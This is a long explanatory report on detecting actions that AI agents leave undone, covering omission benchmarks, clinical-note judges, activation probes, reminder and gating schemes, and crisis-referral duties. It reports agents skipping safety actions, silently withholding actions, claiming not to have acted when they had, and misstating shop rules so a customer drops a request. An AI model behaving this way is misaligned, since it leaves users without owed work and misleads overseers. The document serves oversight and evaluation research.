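### Actions missing from a coding agent's trace

ObligationBench, which Feng and colleagues published in October 2026, tests the harder task of finding missing actions without a complete version of the trace for comparison. It contains 240 traces from coding agents, half of which lack at least one required safety action, such as removing a secret key after using it.

The researchers ran agents based on four models on tasks from three software benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol then selected runs that might lack a safety action and listed what was missing. For each selected task, the researchers reran the agent until it produced a run with nothing missing. Two experienced software engineers separately checked the lists against the full traces. They agreed on the complete list in 82.2% of cases, then discussed the others and discarded the ambiguous ones. The 120 incomplete runs lack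 339 actions, an average of 2.83 per run.

Each tested model received the task and the whole trace and had to list the missing actions. A list is an exact match if it includes every missing action and nothing else. The table shows some of the 14 existing models and, in the last row, ObligationGuard, the researchers' own model.

| Model | Recall | Exact match | Incomplete runs on which it reported something | Complete runs with a false alarm |
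|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.97% | 9.17% | 93% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.79% | 9.17% | 91% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.15% | 10.00% | 63% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.34% | 0.83% | 65% | 27% |
| Qwen3Guard | 5.60% | 0.83% | 29% | 17% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 1.77% | 0.00% | 27% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% | 0% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.52% | 21.67% | 86% | 11% |

No existing model found as many as half of the missing actions, and the best exact-match result was 12 of the 120 incomplete runs. Claude Opus 4.8 reported something missing on 93% of these runs, so its answer is more useful for flagging runs that a person should check than for listing the remaining actions. It also raised a false alarm on about one in five complete runs.

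Qwen3Guard, AgentDoG and Llama Guard are guard models, trained to recognise unsafe content or actions. None found more than 5.60% of the missing actions. Llama Guard 3 never reported anything, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of complete runs. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to training that teaches these models to judge recorded actions. Operators who already run a guard model therefore shouldn't assume that it detects missing actions.

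Models missed more when an obligation arose early in the run and when there were several at once. The next table gives averages for five of the stronger models.

| Incomplete runs | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 actions between the first obligation and the end | 42.82% | 12.41% |
| More than 16 actions in between | 25.48% | 3.87% |
| One missing action | 58.33% | 30.83% |
| Five missing actions | 23.56% | 0.00% |

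These two effects probably overlap, because Feng and colleagues measured distance from the earliest obligation in each run, and a run with five obligations is more likely to have an early one than a run with a single obligation. Precision fell less with distance, from 84.70% to 76.80%, so the models' reports on longer stretches were still mostly right but left out more. Questioning the model several times during a long run may help, but ObligationBench contains only finished runs and can't be used to test this.

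### Training on invented omissions

To train ObligationGuard, Feng and colleagues needed many traces whose missing actions were known. Labelling real traces is slow, so they chose the omissions first and generated traces to fit.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 10,000 templates, each with a task, its circumstances, its safety requirements and any actions the agent would leave undone. In one template, an agent restores a customer's missing invoices from an encrypted backup. It has to decrypt the backup into a temporary file, which later jobs on the same machine could read. The planned omission is that the agent never deletes the file. Other templates have no planned omission. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote traces from these templates, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40,000 of the traces.

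Training raised the model's recall from 15.34% to 57.52% and its exact-match rate from 0.83% to 21.67%, and reduced its false alarms. Training on the same number of traces generated without templates gave 45.43% and 8.33%, so planning the omissions in advance helped. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 62.54% and 25.83% with the same training, but still failed to identify more than a third of the missing actions.

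The comparison may favour ObligationGuard because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote its training data, drafted the benchmark's answers and decided whether a model's wording matched an answer. However, two engineers corrected the answers, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of a sample of 400 matching decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on the benchmark than ObligationGuard. Every score in the table is also affected by how runs were chosen for annotation. GPT-5.6 Sol selected them, so the benchmark leaves out any omissions in the runs it passed over, and recall on all real omissions could be lower.

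### Returning the findings before the agent stops

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a list of missing actions helps an agent that is about to finish. They ran a coding agent based on Qwen3.8-27B on 186 tasks from SusVibes, the security-focused benchmark they had used to count omissions. When the agent first tried to stop, it received either nothing, a general reminder to recheck for safety problems, or a guard model's list of missing actions. The agent could then continue working, but it received no second message.

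| Message at the first attempt to stop | Tasks completed securely |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| General reminder | 8.1% |
| List from Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.4% |
| List from ObligationGuard | 15.1% |

A specific list helped more than a reminder to look again, as expected if the agent, like other models, has trouble noticing what is absent. In the Rdiffweb task, untrained Qwen3-8B suggested clearing a cookie when the user logs out, which did not fix the flaw. ObligationGuard identified the missing check for expired sessions, and the agent added it.

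The list mostly helped with code that already worked. Before the message from ObligationGuard, 39 programs worked but were insecure. Of these, 16 became secure and another three stopped working. Only one of the 135 programs that had not worked became both functional and secure. One of the 12 secure programs became insecure. A reviewer's list can therefore lead an agent to break finished work, so it makes sense to rerun the functional tests after any repair.

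### Facts missing from clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) looks more closely at why judges miss omissions and which changes to the question help. (Fox works at Composo, an evaluation company.) Some doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. The study tested whether a judge comparing the transcript with the note notices when an important fact from the consultation is missing. The missing item is a sentence rather than an action, but the judge's task is similar because the transcript shows what the note should contain, much as the customer's message shows that a safety report is due.

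The researchers could not use doctors' own notes as the correct answers, because every note they checked differed materially from its transcript. Instead, they had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing the note. Other models checked the list, and the researchers used it to repair the note. They then deleted one fact at a time from the repaired note.

Deleting a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared more than once in a note. A panel of models from different developers checked whether the fact was gone and whether the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct and a flawed version. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered fact in the other 202.

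The main test compared eight simple judges, all running on the same GPT-family model without reasoning. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score, and the researchers queried it either once or eight times. The first measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it left something out.

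In practice, a judge sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no judges flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete ones. Changing the criteria or the answer format mostly raised or lowered both rates together. Automatically rewriting the prompt didn't lead to lasting improvement at these settings either.

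The result depends partly on the judge. A Gemini-family judge showed the same gap between omissions and additions, but with one prompt it flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of complete notes. That judge also used some reasoning, so the difference could come from the model, the reasoning or both.

### Listing the facts first and checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question with many narrow ones. Their pipeline works in four steps.

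1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A typical list has about 39 facts.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge checks the note for each fact separately. The pipeline then takes a second look at any fact that the judge marked as absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

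The researchers also tested a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, that tells the model to list the facts and then check each one within the same answer. The prompt worked well only when the model had room to reason. The operator flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. The table compares both methods with the best of the simple judges, first on the constructed notes and then on 261 notes from commercial scribes. A panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of the commercial notes and found no errors in the others.

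| Method | Constructed notes with an omission flagged | Complete constructed notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Other real notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

On the constructed notes, both methods found several times as many omissions as the simple judge, with no more false alarms. The single prompt found more omissions than the pipeline and cost about 5 cents per note instead of 45. But the pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to check, while the single prompt returns only a score.

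Both methods raised far more alarms on the real notes. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because the panel applied a strict standard and may have left real omissions unconfirmed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt found 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. It found only slightly more of the notes with omissions than the simple judge did, but raised about half as many false alarms. An operator would likewise have to set the threshold using the company's own records.

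Most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts rather than the list. When a simple judge received the pipeline's list but still gave one overall score, its ability to rank pairs rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A version of the pipeline with a similar list and a verdict on each fact reached 0.79. Giving the simple judge more room to reason, without a list, raised its ranking ability to 0.67.

Detection also depends on how the pipeline combines the verdicts. Coverage averaged over about 38 facts was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, so a threshold on the average barely separates the two. In one set of notes, flagging any missing critical fact found 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average found 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

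The pipeline resembles the method the researchers used to build the benchmark, which could have inflated the pipeline's results. A separate recipe with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well, which suggests that the listing itself helped. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which system gave which answer, and agreed with the pipeline each time. However, the physician was one of the study's authors, and the sample was small.

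### Agreeing on which omissions matter

The pipeline's low false-alarm rate depends on raising an alarm only when a "critical" fact is missing. When the researchers let missing supporting facts trigger an alarm too, detection on the constructed notes rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes, because even a good note leaves out many minor details.

Two models that graded the importance of facts without written guidance agreed little, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.662. The second test used different models and more facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. An independent clinician who applied the rubric to 12 findings gave the same grade for nine and differed by one grade for the other three.

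Models can agree on a grade and still be wrong. The physician author regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's alarm, calling one critical at first and six after a second look with more context. The physician considered all ten clinically important, but the pipeline's threshold was lower than the physician's. For the laptop, the shop should write down which missing actions justify waking somebody at night and which can wait for a weekly review.

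### The omission that both methods miss

Neither method reliably found a fact that was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. In one example, the examination section no longer records a critical finding, but the doctor's conclusion still mentions it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind and the single prompt flagged four, and more reasoning did not help.

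In 55 of the 61 such pairs the researchers built, the surviving mention of the fact was under a different heading, so a colleague who reads only the examination section would not see it. One could still argue that these notes aren't deficient, since a careful reader can find the fact. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would treat the omission as a misplaced fact, but they haven't tested this.

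The same problem occurs in agent traces. Suppose the agent writes "swollen battery, safety team to be informed" in the refund's comment field. A judge that looks for any mention of the battery and the safety team will find one, even though nobody filed a report. The judge must check whether the safety team's system accepted a report on this laptop, and must not count a mention anywhere else.

### A procedure for traces

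An operator could adapt the clinical method to an agent as follows.

1. **List the duties.** Give the model the policy and the customer's messages, but not the agent's actions. Ask for each duty together with the policy clause and the message that triggered it. If the model could see the trace, it might list only the duties that the agent dealt with.
2. **Check each duty separately.** Ask whether the trace shows that the agent fulfilled this duty, and allow the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear".
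3. **Require evidence.** A "yes" must cite a particular receipt. An ordinary program then confirms that the receipt exists, belongs to the right order and does not report an error. After a "no", search the trace and the other system again before raising an alarm.
4. **Act on individual duties.** Raise an alarm if any important duty is unfulfilled, and name it.

In the laptop case, the first step should produce two duties, a refund and a safety report. For the refund, the model can cite the payment system's confirmation. For the report, it might cite the agent's message that "the safety team has been told". The program would reject that citation because a message from the agent isn't a receipt. The duty would then count as unfulfilled unless a search of the safety team's system found a report.

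The evidence rule protects only against a wrong "yes". A model can't cite an event that never happened, so the reliability of a "no" depends on how complete the records are. Wrong actions still need a separate check. The pipeline's coverage score was worse than every simple judge at ranking notes with added or altered content, because an invented fact doesn't reduce the number of true facts in a note. Similarly, an agent could fulfil both laptop duties and wrongly refund another customer's order.

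### The list is still the weak point

If the model leaves the safety report off the list in the first step, no later step looks for it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models judge single items with how well they list all the items that meet a requirement. In one test, models received 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one model family, F1 for judging words one at a time rose from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.77 in the largest. F1 for listing all the words that fit was lower, rising from 0.26 to 0.48. These models answered without reasoning first.

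A second model does not reliably catch omissions. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in finished lists, models noticed extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A model that reviews a list of duties may therefore shorten it, by removing doubtful entries and adding few new ones.

Reasoning helps when a short rule defines the list. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing on the word task shrank from 0.26 to almost nothing. When models had to write tests for a program from a prose description, reasoning narrowed the gap for a Claude Opus model but not for GPT-5.1. Many duties are closer to writing these tests, because someone has to work out from general instructions what a particular case requires.

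An operator can reduce how much the model has to list by asking it, for each clause of the policy, whether anything in the chat makes that clause apply. A policy with 60 clauses needs 60 narrow questions, but the model no longer has to remember the clause on dangerous products by itself. This costs more, and the model still has to recognise that "the case has puffed up" describes a swollen battery.

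Extracting duties clause by clause also misses any duty that no clause states. In the clinical study, the transcript stated the facts, and the extracting model recovered 646 of the 650 that people had written down for the same consultations. That figure covers only the lists that passed the researchers' checks, but it suggests that listing can work well when the source is explicit. The user who wanted a "Remember me" login, however, never mentioned expired sessions. To list a check for expired sessions, a model has to know how secure logins work and realise that the knowledge applies.

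### Reading the model's activations before it acts

All the methods so far examine text. *Beyond the Black Box*, from May 2026, instead uses the agent's activations, the numbers its language model computes internally as it processes text. At each step, before the agent produces any output, a small classifier called a probe uses these numbers to predict whether the step requires a tool. If the probe predicts that a tool is required and the agent is about to answer without calling one, the software could pause the agent or ask a person to review the step.

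The researchers, who work at the bank Barclays, trained probes for two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They used recorded tool-using conversations in which the reference answer showed whether the next step was a tool call. A sparse autoencoder converted each model's activations into a large set of features, most of them inactive at any one time. The probe then weighed a selection of these features.

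On conversations not used in training, the probe classified 75.3% of steps correctly for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. For GPT-OSS, it recognised 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and raised a false alert at 225 of the 966 that didn't. In a separate replay, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged 75.5% of these 343 missed calls. That is roughly its success rate on all steps that need a tool, so missed calls were no harder for the probe to detect than other steps that needed a tool.

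A simpler probe on the raw activations scored higher on the same kind of test, at 81.8% for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma. The researchers preferred the sparse features because a person can inspect which ones contributed to an alert. Several of the strongest features responded to numbers, measurements or formal language. The probe may therefore be recognising the kinds of request that usually need a tool, which is weaker evidence than a sign that the model internally represented the need to act. Removing the ten strongest features changed four of ten predictions for GPT-OSS, but this tested only the probe's output, not the agent's behaviour.

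Without retraining, the probes matched the correct answer on BFCL, another tool-use benchmark, at 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. Gemma's result is weak evidence about omissions, because the model missed only 0.2% of the required calls. It called a tool at almost every step, including 98.5% of those that needed none. The researchers conclude that an operator would have to reset the alert threshold for each new set of tools.

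The probe needs no written list of duties while it runs, but its training labels serve a similar purpose. If the reference answers omit safety reports, the probe learns that no tool is needed at those steps. It also predicts only whether some tool is needed. When the agent issues the laptop refund, it does call a tool, so the probe has nothing to flag. An alert could come only later, when the agent is about to write its closing message, and it would not identify the missing action. The operator also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online interface generally do not provide.

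## Where detection fails in open-ended dialogue

The methods described so far work best when a policy or form states what the agent has to do. In conversation, people hint at what they want, attach conditions to it, change it or drop it, often without saying so clearly. An agent can fulfil some duties just by saying something, which leaves no tool call, and many conversations never formally end. A detector therefore has trouble determining what the duty was, what the agent did, and when to compare the two.

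### One conversation, four possible duties

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support agent on Tuesday. She asks the agent to refund a keyboard that arrived broken, cancel her order for a monitor, and order a blue laptop sleeve if it comes back into stock by Friday. A few messages later she adds, "Leave the monitor for now." She also mentions that her new charger gets very hot, so she has stopped leaving it plugged in overnight.

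The agent refunds the keyboard, replies that it will keep an eye on the sleeve, and ignores the remark about the charger. The customer thanks it and stops writing. The sleeve comes back into stock on Thursday, but the agent doesn't order it.

The table shows what three kinds of check might report on Saturday. The rule checker has one response rule for each type of request, plus the rule about swollen batteries. The ledger receives stock updates from the warehouse. The model reviewer reads the policy and the conversation, but not the stock records.

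| Possible duty | Rule checker | Ledger | Model reviewer | Where competent people could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the keyboard | Fulfilled | Closed, with a payment receipt | Fulfilled | Nowhere |
| Cancel the monitor | Violated, because no cancellation followed the request | Cancelled by the customer | Withdrawn | Whether she dropped the request or postponed it |
| Order the sleeve | Nothing to report, because no stock update reached the trace | Overdue since Friday | Unclear | Whether the agent agreed to order it or only to watch for it |
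| Respond to the hot charger | Nothing to report, because she mentioned no swollen battery | No entry | Possible safety report missing | Whether the agent owed a report, a warning, a question or nothing |

The checks give the same result only for the keyboard. The rule checker raises a false alarm about the monitor because its rule has no exception for a withdrawn request. The ledger detects the sleeve only because it receives stock updates. Only the model reviewer might detect the charger, and another run of the same model might miss it.

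Better software would fix some of these errors but not the disagreements in the last column. Only the customer knows what she meant, so if the monitor ships on Wednesday and the shop accepts no cancellations after that, reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the agent should have told her or she had already settled the matter.

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two people audited 150 failed conversations to judge whether each simulated user had stuck to its assigned goal. They marked a case "uncertain" if the judgment depended on how the user would have replied to a question the agent never asked. They agreed on 145 of the 150 cases, but they could read a written statement of what each user wanted. A shop's reviewers have no such statement, so they would probably agree less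 often.

### What a request obliges an agent to do

Researchers worked on duties that arise from talk long before language models. In 1994, Traum and Allen, in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, described a system that planned freight shipments in conversation with a person. It used rules like these:

| What happens in the conversation | Resulting obligation |
|---|---|
| A speaker makes a promise or accepts a request | The speaker must do what was promised or accepted |
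| A speaker makes a request | The listener must accept or reject it, and say which |
| A speaker asks a question | The listener must answer |
| A listener does not understand an utterance, or finds it incorrect | Somebody must repair it |

Under the rules, the customer's request for the sleeve obliges the agent to tell her whether it will order one, but the agent has to order it only if it accepts. A ledger could easily merge these two duties. The agent replied that it would "keep an eye on" the sleeve, which commits it to less than she asked for. A strict reviewer could say that the agent never properly answered the request, while a lenient one could say that any customer would take the reply as a yes.

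The duty to respond is the easier of the two to check. The agent must meet it in its next reply, and can do so by either accepting or refusing the request. Traum and Allen also let an agent that doesn't know the answer to a question meet the duty by saying so. A program could therefore list the requests and questions in each customer message and check that the reply addresses every one. This would catch many ignored requests within seconds, but it would not show whether the agent later kept its promises.

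Hints are harder to handle. The remark about the charger is neither a request nor a question, so none of these rules requires a response to it. The rules also don't cover requests that the speaker withdraws.

An agent that treats every hint as a request will often be wrong. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ProactiveBench, which contains 233 events from people's coding and writing sessions. The agent must decide when to offer help without being asked, and a separate model judges each decision. Using the researchers' memory system, PRO-MEMORY, three models missed 4.5% to 22% of the occasions that the judge model marked as calling for help, but the judge also rejected 38% to 42% of their offers. A detector that counts every unanswered hint as an omission faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, and it also has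 to rely on a model's judgment of what users wanted.

### Testing whether agents act on a later cue

Remembering to do something at the right moment, which psychologists call "prospective memory", differs from recalling a fact when asked. In *TriggerBench* (2026), models were nearly perfect at recalling information from conversations of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but much worse at acting on it unprompted when a cue appeared. An agent that can repeat the customer's request for a sleeve word for word may still fail to order the sleeve on Thursday.

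*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this ability with a task based on a psychological exercise called Virtual Week. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity, and decides whether any of its postponed tasks is now due. The week contains 81 scored tasks. Some depend on an event in the scene and others on the time. Fifteen depend on information in places such as an inbox or a booking portal, which the agent sees only if it checks them. Eleven messages during the week cancel, reschedule or otherwise change a task, and the menu of actions includes decoys.

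The main score, Set-F1, combines missed tasks with wrong actions:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due tasks that the agent performed on time, FP the number of actions it took that were not due, and FN the number of due tasks it omitted. Suppose one agent performs 60 of the 81 due tasks on time and takes 15 actions that were not due. It scores 120 / (120 + 15 + 21), or 0.77. A more cautious agent that performs 51 tasks on time and takes one action that was not due also scores 0.77, although it omits 30 tasks instead of 21. Omissions therefore have to be counted separately.

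Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. The set-up with the highest average score, 65.1%, let the agent switch on periodic reminders to check for new information. In the abstract, they report this figure as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the detailed results, they report that GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up.

More frequent reminders mostly replaced missed tasks with wrong actions. With automatic reminders every 30 minutes, the agents performed 47.2% of the tasks that had changed since the user set them, compared with 37.5% without reminders, but wrong actions across the eight runs rose from 199 to 489. In every set-up, the agents did at most half of the changed tasks on time, and at most half of those carried over from an earlier day.

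Tasks that required the agent to check something outside the chat were the hardest. The best set-up completed 16.7% of them, excluding those that needed only a clock. The sleeve example belongs to this group because the sleeve's return to stock appears in the warehouse's system, not in the chat.

### Keeping up with changes and cancellations

Later systems improved on these scores by storing postponed tasks explicitly. The system in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) records a trigger, an action and a status for each task. After every new message, a language model decides whether to reschedule a task, replace its action or cancel it, and ordinary code applies the change. With this store, DeepSeek-Chat's score on *PM-Bench* rose from 67.7% to 82.9%, and the number of tasks it missed from earlier days fell from four of seven to none.

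Tasks that a later message had changed remained a problem. Only nine of these in the week count towards the score, and DeepSeek-Chat missed two of them with the store and five without it. Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a phone, improved from 4.2% to 66.2% overall but still missed seven of the nine. It could keep a list of tasks once the software gave it a fixed format, but it rarely detected changes to them.

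PRO-MEMORY scored between 70% and 76% on *PM-Bench* with five models. It links each task to the messages that support it, so the agent can reread the original request and any later changes. When Bei and colleagues replaced these linked messages with the most recent ones, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 8.45 points and its wrong actions more than doubled.

Searching for related messages is not enough to tell whether an action is due. In one example, a user plans to call an insurance desk at a set time and later cancels the call. Two competing memory systems retrieved the plan when related topics came up and proposed the call too early. One of them proposed it again after the cancellation. An omission detector built on the same kind of search could report the cancelled call as missing.

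PRO-MEMORY drops a one-off task as soon as the agent issues the action. This keeps the agent from repeating itself, but Bei and colleagues note that issuing an action does not show that it achieved the user's goal. If the order for the sleeve returned an error, the task would already be gone from the list. Traum and Allen's system removes an obligation even earlier, when it forms the intention to respond, though it restores the obligation if it drops that intention. Removing items this early may suit a list that guides an agent, but it does not suit a record that a detector uses to find missed actions.

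### Showing the list or enforcing it

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* found that a gate worked best on projects with fixed steps, where a program could calculate which steps were allowed. It repeated the comparison on *PM-Bench*, where someone has to judge from free text whether a task is due. A model compiled the list of tasks from the messages. In the conditions with directives, the same model also acted as a matcher, reading each scene and announcing the tasks it classified as due.

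The table gives averages over four runs of the same simulated week.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B: Set-F1 | Qwen3-235B: tasks missed | Qwen3.6-35B: Set-F1 | Qwen3.6-35B: tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 42% | 0.63 | 43% |
| Its own written ledger | 0.71 | 37% | 0.66 | 44% |
| The compiled list of tasks | 0.77 | 34% | 0.72 | 38% |
| Directives from the matcher | 0.71 | 25% | 0.72 | 36% |
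| Directives, and a gate that refused anything the matcher did not consider due | 0.70 | 28% | 0.55 | 56% |
| Directives, and a gate that refused only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 30% | 0.66 | 44% |

Showing the list gave the best combined score for the larger model and tied for the best for the smaller one. It reduced the larger model's false alarms from about eight per run to one and nearly eliminated actions on cancelled or rescheduled tasks. Even with the list, the agent did not look for hidden information and missed all 15 tasks that depended on it.

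With the smaller model, enforcing the matcher's mistaken judgements made the agent perform worse than it did working from the transcript alone. The matcher recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due. Based on the matcher's output, the gate blocked about 21 actions per run, about 17 of which were correct. As a result, the agent missed more than half of its tasks.

For the larger model, directives left the fewest tasks undone, at 25% compared with 34% for the list, though the combined score does not show this. Fewer tasks were missed because directives prompted the agent to check the clock and other sources more than twice as often. They also caused about 16 false alarms per run, which could be acceptable for reminders about a hot charger but not for purchases.

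All these figures come from one simulated week, so they show little about other conversations. The keywords that trigger an update to the list were also chosen with that week's wording in mind, so a real customer could cancel a request in words the program doesn't look for.

### Requests that lose their purpose

A request can also become pointless without anyone withdrawing it. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) describes a host who asked an office robot called Alice to tell him when a project manager arrived. The manager found the host first, and the two were already talking when Alice came over about 90 seconds later to announce the arrival. Alice had a trigger and an action, but no record of why the host wanted to know.

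If Alice had stayed silent, a response rule would have reported an omission, and most people would have disagreed. But Khalastchi does not conclude that the robot should have dropped the task on its own authority, because the host might have wanted a formal announcement, and a purpose the robot only infers cannot silently cancel an explicit instruction. He suggests recording the requested action, the desired outcome and the current status separately. When the outcome seems to have been achieved another way, a policy determines whether the robot acts, waits or asks.

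Suppose the customer had mentioned on Wednesday that her sister had given her a sleeve. If the agent still orders one on Thursday, it follows the instruction but probably annoys her. Ordering nothing is probably what she wants, but she hasn't authorized the agent to drop the request. A short question would settle it, so a detector could accept either an order or a question as fulfilling the duty, and report a failure only when the agent does neither.

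A recorded withdrawal of a request can be misleading too, because the agent's own mistake may have prompted it. Xie and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the personality of simulated customers until agents failed more often, while checking that each task remained possible. In one conversation, a customer wanted to change the laptop on her order but asked the agent to update the delivery address first. She confirmed the agent's summary, but the agent then wrongly decided that the shop allowed only one change to that order and asked her to choose. She chose the address, and the agent never changed the laptop.

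A ledger could reasonably list the laptop request as dropped by the customer, since she gave it up when the agent offered her a choice. The omission is still the agent's, because a false statement about the shop's rules led her to drop the request. To find the omission, a reviewer has to check why she withdrew the request as well as what she said.

Success rates fell in all 28 combinations of agent and task area when agents faced the rewritten customers, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. The customers often revealed their requests one at a time or confirmed only part of a plan. In one recurring failure, the agent took an irreversible action on the item the customer had confirmed and left the other items unresolved. These customers came from a search for failures, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary customers run into the same problems.

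### Duties that an agent fulfils by speaking

An agent's own words can't prove that it filed a report, but if it is required to warn a customer about her charger, it does so by sending a message that contains the warning. There is no tool call to look for and no separate system to check for a record. A log from the chat service can confirm only that the message reached her.

The reviewer then has to judge whether the wording amounts to a warning. "Please unplug the charger and stop using it" does. "Chargers often run warm, so there is probably nothing to worry about" mentions the same danger but reassures the user. "You may want to keep an eye on that" falls between the two, and reviewers would disagree on whether it is a warning.

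Refusals raise the same difficulty. *AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version and hold back in the other, for example because two documents contradict each other. To pass the second version, the agent must say that it refuses or ask for clarification. Stopping silently does not count, because the user would not know that anything was wrong.

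In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they withheld the action but never said so. The tool-call logs of these runs would look the same as those of a proper refusal. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed it hadn't, so a reviewer who read only the closing message would have been misled.

The models also had trouble judging when inaction was right. The best of the 17, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Models that were good at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back. An operator who uses one of these models to review another should therefore expect the reviewer to mistake some correct refusals for omissions.

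An operator can make some required statements easier to check by having the agent deliver them through a tool call. For example, a shop could give its agent a tool that sends a standard safety warning about chargers. The trace would then contain the call, the product and the exact text. The warning would sound less natural, and the agent would still have to recognise when to send it.

### Referring a user to a crisis service

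California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. The law does not cover chatbots used only for customer service.

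The required notice is relatively easy to verify because software outside the model can display it and log the time, the text and the hotline it names. A reviewer may still have to check that the hotline serves the user's country.

The trigger is much harder to detect. A user who writes "I want to kill myself" has plainly expressed a suicidal thought, but a user who asks who will look after her dog from next week, after several messages about feeling like a burden, may have expressed one too. Clinicians could disagree about whether the second user's words require the notice, and a phrase-matching rule would not flag them. The relevant messages may also be days apart, in what the software treats as separate conversations.

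From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referral notices they issued, but this figure cannot show how many referrals they missed. An operator that issued 10,000 notices may have missed 100 users or 10,000, and its report would be the same in both cases. A poor detector would even produce a smaller, less alarming number. To estimate the missed referrals, someone would have to examine conversations in which no notice appeared.

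An unnecessary notice takes a few seconds to read, while a missed one may leave a person in danger without help, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. But a user who receives a hotline number after every figure of speech may stop reading the notices or stop confiding in the chatbot. Asking the user directly is sometimes better than guessing, but the chatbot should give the notice without waiting for an answer, since the user may never reply.

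### When to check a conversation that does not end

An end-of-session check for missed actions has no obvious time to run in open-ended dialogue, because nobody knows when the conversation is over. A customer who thanks the agent might return in ten minutes with a follow-up question, or next month with a different problem.

Deleting old requests keeps the list from growing endlessly but hides omissions. Alice's software sometimes deleted pending tasks after a set time, and Khalastchi warns that letting all tasks expire risks losing an obligation that still matters. The sleeve request can expire on Friday because the customer chose that date. "Leave the monitor for now" has no date, so the entry needs a set time for the agent to ask again. The day before the monitor ships would be sensible, since the customer's options change after that.

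When to check for a missed action depends on the type of duty. As soon as the agent replies to a question, a program can check whether the reply answers it. The program should check a conditional request whenever the condition might have changed, which requires a connection to the system where the change would appear. For a vague promise such as "I'll look into it", the program can set a default follow-up date, though the customer may have expected an answer sooner.

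### Confirming tasks or reviewing a sample

An operator can reduce the uncertainty by having the agent confirm each task with the customer before treating it as one. The agent states the action, the condition, the deadline and any limit, and the customer confirms them. In the example, the agent would ask whether to buy the sleeve automatically and up to what price, and whether to cancel the monitor, keep it or ask again before it ships. The confirmed tasks can then go into a ledger, and the rules and clocks from earlier sections apply to them.

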